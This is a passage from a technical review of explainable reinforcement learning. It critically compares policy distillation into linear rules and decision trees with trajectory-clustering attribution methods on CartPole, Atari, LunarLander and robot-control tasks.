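where $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ the pole's angle. The rule pushes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise, so a pole that leans or falls to the right gets a push to the right, which is what a person would do. Rules of this form scored the maximum of 500 in all ten test episodes, for each of three training algorithms.

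A full score shows that the rule is a good controller but not that the network follows it, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the two choose the same action. Many linear rules can balance a pole, so the score does little to constrain the weights. For example, *ReShap*, a later method in the same line of work, also performs well on CartPole, but its rule for a PPO policy gives the angle 6.5 times the weight of the angular velocity, while SILVER's published rule for PPO weights them equally. The two rules may come from different training runs, so this difference doesn't show that either is unfaithful to its network.

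The second test, MountainCar, has a car in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill. SILVER's rule for DQN amounts to pushing in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed. The rules printed for the other two algorithms would fail in the standard environment, where the position $x$ stays between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity $\dot{x}$ between −0.07 and 0.07. With those values, $0.35x - \dot{x} - 0.3$ and $0.003x - \dot{x} - 0.12$ are always negative, so both rules always push right and the car never gets out. Yet the paper reports that these two rules outperformed the original networks. The variables may have been on a different scale, but the formulas taken at face value give the wrong policy.

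The Shapley values may also contribute little. By completeness, a state's Shapley values add up to the chosen action's number minus the average action number. With two actions, this sum has only two possible values, so it reveals the action, which the analyst could have obtained by running the policy. And a small change to a state need not alter the choice, even if the state's Shapley values lie midway between two cluster centres.

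### From two actions to eighteen

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends the method to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with nine actions and Road Runner with 18. A neural network first condenses each stack of four screen images into 16 numbers. The method then picks one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner. With this many clusters, a state's position among them no longer determines its action, so the method labels each boundary state with the action the original policy would take there. It then fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labeled states as surrogate models.

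Thirty-six examples are very few for fitting a model that chooses among nine actions using 16 variables. *ReShap* (2026) drops the boundary states and fits the same three kinds of surrogate to every state the policy visited in 1,000 episodes. It still computes Shapley values, but only to comment on the result. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's for Ms. Pac-Man, Road Runner and LunarLander, a simulated moon landing with eight physical variables and four actions.

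| Policy | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The very poor results for linear explanation in the last column come mostly from the way the actions are numbered. The linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the agent fires the left engine in half of a set of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts 2, the main engine, which is wrong in all of them. *ReShap* itself calls this use of regression ill-posed.

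Logistic regression is the fairer linear model because the numbering of the actions doesn't affect it. It computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the largest sum, so the boundary between any two actions is flat. Trees get higher returns than logistic models for four of the seven policies in the table and lower returns for the other three. The logistic model keeps at least 74% of the return for six of the seven, so flat boundaries are evidently enough for most of these choices.

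Fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action, gives another ranking. On the DQN lander, the tree agrees with the policy in 78% of states and the logistic model in 73%, but the logistic model earns more than four times as much reward. The earlier Atari study found the same mismatch on its boundary states. A logistic model of a PPO policy in Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9% fidelity but scored poorly, while a tree for Road Runner had 54.7% fidelity but outscored the original policy. Fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline, like the 71.4% in the maze study. Two of the Atari policies, both trained with A2C, took the same action in every state, so a surrogate can match them perfectly while ignoring the screen.

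### A different rule in each region

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one variable with a threshold, and ends at a leaf that names an action. Different leaves can use different variables, so a tree can express both of the patterns that a linear map cannot. Two thresholds on one variable pick out a middle range. For the ball whose side and spin have to agree, a tree can test the side first and then the spin, and its four leaves reproduce all four cases exactly, which no additive map can do. The usual training procedure might not find that tree, because it adds one test at a time and chooses each for its immediate improvement. If the four cases are equally common, neither variable gives any improvement as the first test.

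Decision trees struggle with slanted boundaries, which linear models represent easily. The boundary in SILVER's CartPole rule depends on a weighted sum of four variables, and a tree that compares one variable at a time has to approximate it with a staircase. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, avoided this problem in a similar pole-balancing task by giving the tree an extra variable, the angle plus a multiple of the angular velocity. A single threshold on this variable produces a slanted boundary. With the extra variable, a tree with a depth of at most seven kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

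The other weakness is the jump at each border, since every state in a leaf gets the same action. Suppose a tree with eight equal leaves imitates the linear controller $u = -0.5x$ for positions between −1 and 1. Just right of the target its push is −0.0625, and just left of it +0.0625. An object at 0.03 moves to −0.0325, then back to 0.03, and so on forever, whereas the original controller would halve the distance every time. Al-Tamari and Kadour saw the same thing in their tree, which switched the direction of its force rapidly where the neural network had acted smoothly. The reward was the same because it counted only the steps for which the pole stayed up, but on a real machine such switching wears out the motor. (They put the resulting swing at about 0.5 radians to each side, which cannot be right, because the episode ends at 0.2095.)

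Linear model trees reduce the jumps by putting a weighted sum in each leaf instead of a fixed action. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) uses one to imitate an agent that docks a ship, and treats the weights in each leaf as the explanation for states in that region. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) applies the idea to a PPO policy for a pendulum. A V-shaped response needs two leaves, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, and the linear controller needs only one leaf. Some jumps remain because the sums in neighbouring leaves may give different actions at the border between their regions, and the reader has to study a full set of weights for every leaf.

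The main drawback of both kinds of tree is their size. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with 50 input variables had about 1,800 questions each at a depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A reader can still trace a single decision through at most 15 or 20 comparisons, but can't grasp the whole policy by reading the tree.

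*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compared decision trees of up to 1,024 leaves with the networks they imitated on ten tasks. Most trees performed nearly as well as the networks. On the pendulum task, the tree averaged −207 and the network −174, and the tree's scores varied about twice as much between episodes. On two simulated walking and running robots, the trees earned about half as much reward as the networks. After pruning, a CartPole tree performed as well with six leaves as at full size, and a tree for a version of LunarLander with continuous actions averaged 206 with 32 leaves, compared with 237 at full size.

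The number of leaves is only a proxy for a tree's readability. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, note that studies with human readers are costly, so researchers use such measures instead. A large tree that tests speeds and angles may well be easier to follow than a small one that tests the Atari features, where a typical test is whether feature 13, whose meaning is unknown, exceeds 0.81.

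### What a perfect copy would leave out

A surrogate that agreed with its policy in every state would earn the same return, but a reader still could not tell from the rule alone why some episodes go well and others badly. A perfect copy of Policy B, the pendulum policy that lets the rod tip over to the left, would include the counterclockwise torque that sends the rod through a full rotation. To recognize this torque as a mistake, a reader would need to know the physics and the reward, or see recordings of what happens.

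An imperfect copy can even outperform the original. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree trained to imitate a PPO agent earned 23.3% more reward than the agent over 100 test episodes. If errors in copying can raise the return, we can't infer much about a copy's return from the number of errors it makes.

Some of a surrogate's errors reduce the reward more than others. Ringer and Tokic found that some branches a policy seldom uses were crucial for keeping the reward high, though they had assumed such branches mattered least. Fidelity does not capture this difference, because a rare emergency counts as only one state among thousands. Errors can also build up, because one wrong action may lead the surrogate into states the original policy never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Al-Tamari and Kadour guarded against this by adding noise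 to the network's actions while collecting data, so that the tree could learn how the network recovers.

Ringer and Tokic's pruning method connects the rule to the return. It removes a few branches, runs the smaller tree in the environment, and restores the branches if the average reward drops too far. This intervention on the policy measures how much a branch contributes to the return. But it averages over all episodes, so a branch that raises the return in one kind of episode and lowers it in another could appear to contribute nothing.

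## Sorting trajectories into groups before explaining them

A single explanation fitted to all episodes can average out effects that differ between kinds of episodes, so some researchers sort trajectories into groups first. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta et al., 2023) introduced such a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. The method looks for the recorded trajectories that led the agent to choose a particular action.

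### From trajectories to clusters

A sequence model, which is a neural network trained to predict how a trajectory continues, reads the observations, actions and rewards and turns each of them into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the trajectory's encoding. An algorithm called X-means then sorts the encodings into clusters. It extends K-means, which assigns each encoding $z$ to the cluster with the nearest centre, by also choosing the number of clusters. For two clusters with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$, an encoding belongs to the first if

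$$\|z - c_1\|^2 < \|z - c_2\|^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (c_1 - c_2)\cdot z > \tfrac12\left(\|c_1\|^2 - \|c_2\|^2\right)$$

The right-hand condition compares one weighted sum with one threshold, so any two of these clusters are linearly separable in the encoding. They may not be linearly separable in the raw variables, because the encoder can combine those variables, for example by computing whether a ball's side and spin agree.

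Using more than two clusters also helps, even without an encoder. Suppose some rods fall to the left, some stay upright and some fall to the right. K-means could sort the raw angles into three clusters, and joining the two outer ones gives the class of all falls. No single weighted sum separates this class from the upright rods. But someone has to notice that the two outer clusters belong together, for example by looking at their returns.

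Deshmukh and colleagues did not compare their clusters with clusters built from the raw variables, so their results don't show how much the encoder contributes or whether a weighted sum would have separated the same groups.

### Retraining without one cluster

To find out how each cluster of trajectories influenced the agent, the researchers retrain the agent without that cluster, using the same initial weights and settings. For a given state, they then compare each retrained policy's action with the original one and keep the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several clusters tie, they pick the one whose removal least changes an encoding of the whole data set. They aim to find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the decision.

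One of their tests used a gridworld with walls, lava and several goals. The agent gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.1 for any other move. The 60 recorded trajectories formed ten clusters, and the researchers illustrated three of them by describing the agent's behaviour. The table shows these three and the two others that received attributions. The published shares of states where the action changed are all multiples of 1/49, so the table gives counts out of 49 states.

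| Cluster removed | Behaviour | States with a changed action | Estimated return from the start | Share of decisions attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.3061 | |
| 1 | Reaching the goal in the top right corner | 2 | 0.3053 | 0% |
| 3 | Crossing the middle of the grid to a goal | 5 | 0.2857 | 37.5% |
| 4 | Not described | 7 | 0.2987 | 12.5% |
| 6 | Not described | 6 | 0.3046 | 50% |
| 9 | Falling into lava | 7 | 0.3046 | 0% |

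Removing cluster 3 lowers the estimated return by about 7%, more than removing any other cluster. Yet half the decisions are attributed to cluster 6, whose removal hardly affects the return. This is partly because ties go to the cluster whose removal changes the data set least, which is cluster 6. Removing the lava cluster changes the data set far more, so that cluster loses almost every tie. Its 0% share therefore does not show that the agent learned nothing from falling into lava.

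Removing one cluster at a time also misses behavior that the agent can learn from more than one cluster. If two clusters both show how to avoid the lava, removing either one may change nothing. The counts of changed states for the ten clusters add up to 40, so in at least nine of the 49 states no single removal changes the action. The algorithm as printed still outputs a cluster for those states, because all ten tie at zero.

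In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the agent steers a submarine, the attributions matched the effects on estimated return even less closely. Removing one of the eight clusters cut the estimated return from 86 to 3, but only 3% of decisions were attributed to that cluster, the smallest share. The largest share, 31%, was attributed to a cluster in which the submarine bursts, and removing it slightly raised the estimate. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's estimate matches or exceeds all the others, but their tables contain five exceptions, two in Seaquest and three for a simulated running robot.

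Each removal of a cluster in Seaquest also changed the action in at least 89% of states. The paper does not report how many actions change after removing the same number of trajectories at random, so it is unclear whether the behaviour in a cluster was responsible.

### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two groups repeated the work in 2024. The original code covered only the gridworld, so both had to rebuild the other environments. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested four claims and found partial support for three: that removing trajectories lowers the estimated return, that the trajectories in a cluster share a recognizable behaviour, and that trajectories from distant parts of the environment can influence a decision. They could recognize the behaviours in the gridworld, but in Seaquest they confirmed only one of the three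 described clusters. They also note that the method attributes each decision to a single cluster, although several may have contributed.

A study with ten participants was not enough to support the claim that people recognize the trajectories behind a decision. The participants picked the attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. In another task, nine of the ten judged one attributed trajectory relevant, but a second attributed trajectory did about as well as a random one.

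Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, concluding that the method is effective. But participants in their larger human study found the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments, where people most need them.

### Groups that trade speed for energy

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (*TREX*, 2026) adapted the method to agents with two objectives, such as running fast and saving energy, whose weights are set by a user. They recorded 25 episodes for each choice of weights, cut them into 20-step segments, encoded the segments with the agent's own network and grouped them with K-means. They then trained a smaller copy of the agent on all the segments, and further copies with one cluster left out each time. Unlike Deshmukh and colleagues, they measured how leaving out a cluster affected the returns.

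The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, with equal weights on speed and energy:

| Segments removed | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In the recordings, the robot makes short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in clusters 1 and 2. It makes sense that a copy trained without the slow hops runs faster and uses more energy, and that a copy trained without the strides of cluster 2 does the opposite. (The paper's discussion section accidentally reverses the result for cluster 0.) Cluster 1 is harder to explain, because removing its fast strides also made the robot faster. Its strides may be slower than those in cluster 2, but the description does not include this detail.

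To rank the clusters, Rajapakse and colleagues use a score that is high if a removal shifts the balance between the objectives:

$$\text{score} = |w_1\,\Delta R_1 - w_2\,\Delta R_2|$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the user's weights, and $\Delta R_1$ and $\Delta R_2$ are the relative drops in the two returns. Removing cluster 0 raises the speed return by 34% and lowers the energy return by 15%, which gives a score of 0.24. The paper reports 0.49 because its HalfCheetah table leaves out the weights, so the scores in that table are not comparable with those for the other two robots.

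The score describes the copies, which can differ considerably from the agent. For a swimming robot whose reward gave speed a weight of 0.25, the copy trained on all the segments earned 36% more for speed than the agent did. That gap is nearly as large as the biggest change from removing any of the six clusters. The paper gives only one number for each copy, without error bars, so some of the smaller differences may come from chance in training.

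A linear explanation could account for the HalfCheetah result too. Slow hops and fast strides are two ends of one scale, and a linear map could express the same trade-off by giving stride length a positive weight for speed and a negative one for energy. Grouping has a clearer advantage when two different movements lead to the same result but the movements between them do not.

### A nonlinear encoder with linear weights on top

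Clusters show which kinds of behaviour occur, but not which moments decide an episode. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, looked for those moments by predicting the final reward from the whole trajectory. A recurrent neural network reads the states and actions in order and produces an encoding for each time step, and a small network turns the last of these into an encoding of the whole episode. A Gaussian process, a flexible method of fitting curves that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then converts the encodings into one number $f_t$ per time step. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers:

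$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t\,f_t$$

For games that end in a win or a loss, the model converts such sums into probabilities.

The encoder and the Gaussian process are nonlinear, so $f_t$ can express a U-shape or an interaction between variables. The last step is linear so that people can read the weights as the importance of each time step. The weights show when something important happens, but not which joint angle or ball position matters or which of its values are good. The sign of a weight has no meaning on its own, because reversing the signs of all the $f_t$ and all the weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

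The weights may also point to the wrong moment. The encoding at step 100 can contain information about all earlier steps, so a mistake at step 60 may show up as a large weight at step 100. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball, as the most important. Those steps do predict the loss, but the agent may have been out of position long before.

To test the weights, Guo and colleagues took the longest unbroken run among the most important steps, replayed the episode up to that point, replaced the agent's actions during the run with random ones, and let the agent finish the game. Their fidelity score is

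$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where $l$ is the length of the run, $T$ the length of the episode, $d$ the change in the final reward and $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change. A lower score is better. If random actions during 10 of 200 steps change the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log 0.05 - \log 0.5 \approx -2.3$. EDGE had the best score in Pong and in two simulated contests between humanoid figures, one between a runner and a blocker and the other between a kicker and a goalkeeper. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

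It gives numbers for a related test, in which the agent had to act randomly at the 30 steps that each method considered most important across many games:

| Game | Fall in win rate, EDGE | Fall in win rate, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 65.5 points | 30.3 points |
| Runner against blocker | 35.1 points | 33.9 points |
| Kicker against goalkeeper | 43.5 points | 41.2 points |

EDGE clearly found more important steps in Pong. In the other two games, its lead over the best rival could be due to chance (p = 0.35 and 0.28 in the supplement to *EDGE*). In the supplement's pendulum test, EDGE predicted the return less accurately than three of its four rivals, although the text states that it was the most accurate. All the rivals use neural networks, so these comparisons don't show how well a weighted sum of the raw variables would have done.

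The Gaussian process also measures how similar whole episodes are, which produces groups without a separate clustering step. In Pong and in the contest between kicker and goalkeeper, 40 episodes formed two groups, one of wins and one of losses. Guo and colleagues call this surprising, but they had trained the model to predict wins and losses. The contest between runner and blocker is more interesting because its episodes formed more than two groups, and nearly all the episodes within a group had the same result. The runner may therefore have several ways of winning or losing, a pattern that a linear map can miss. The paper does not describe how the groups differ.

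### Naming the groups and choosing their number

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, and a person has to watch examples to decide what each one means. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides trajectories wherever the behaviour changes, because a long trajectory may contain several behaviours. In a gridworld with lava and two goals, the researchers found 12 clusters. Some have clear names, such as "crossing lava", but two are both labelled "transition stage", and several others are kinds of exploration. The researchers say that some clusters' meanings are hard to verify by eye.

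They also adjusted a setting of the algorithm until people could interpret the clusters. This is reasonable for a readable summary, but it means the clusters' readability is not evidence that the agent's behaviour really falls into those groups.

The number of groups can depend heavily on technical choices. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) grouped 100 trajectories of a MountainCar policy by the activity in the policy network's second-to-last layer. They got 17 clusters from the 64 numbers in that layer and 42 after compressing those numbers to 13. Some of the 17 clusters mixed different behaviours, such as accelerating to the left and to the right. In *TREX*, Rajapakse and colleagues chose the number of clusters using a standard score for how well separated they are, but one of the clusters still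 visibly consisted of two or more clumps.

An algorithm may also find groups that have little to do with the return. An encoder trained to predict the next state would probably distinguish the pendulum's clockwise and counterclockwise swings because they look different, even though the starting side barely affected Policy A's return. EDGE avoids this problem by training its encoder on the outcome.

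### From a group to a cause

Even if a group has a much lower return than the others, membership in that group may not be the cause. The clustering algorithm uses the whole trajectory, so it can group episodes by their consequences as easily as by their causes. For example, episodes in which the submarine bursts have low returns, but the burst is part of what needs explaining.

The retraining methods do intervene, but on the training data. Their results show how a policy would behave if it had never seen certain recordings, which helps in deciding what data to collect. They do not show what the existing policy should have done differently in a particular episode, because that requires intervening on its actions.

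Remman and Lekkas took this step by replacing the policy's actions with hand-written ones in a region where their clusters suggested the car chose badly between driving straight up the hill and building up speed first. This improved the policy's performance. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank whole trajectories instead of clustering them, based on how much was at stake in their states and how close the agent was to its goal. They then replay the top trajectory, force a different action at one state after another, and let the policy continue from there. Every such change lowered the reward in LunarLander, which is not surprising because they had picked the trajectory with the best outcome among those ranked highest. They also acknowledge that the ranking reveals less about a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are nearly all equally good.

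StateMask, a successor to EDGE, learns from interventions instead of a fixed set of recordings. *RICE* (2024) explains that StateMask trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this leaves the final reward unchanged. The important steps are those where the network keeps the agent's action. This avoids a weakness that *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out in EDGE and similar methods, which can't estimate the importance of states missing from their recordings.

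Grouping could also make linear explanations more useful. For the linear controller, separate lines for starts on the left and on the right fit the return well, and their slopes correctly point towards the target. An analyst could likewise fit one linear map per learned group, but this works only if the groups do not depend on the outcome. In EDGE's group of won games, for example, every game has the same result, so a linear map would have no variation to explain. Groups based on the start of an episode avoid this problem, and the analyst could then shift the actions within each group to test whether the same correction helps in all of them.
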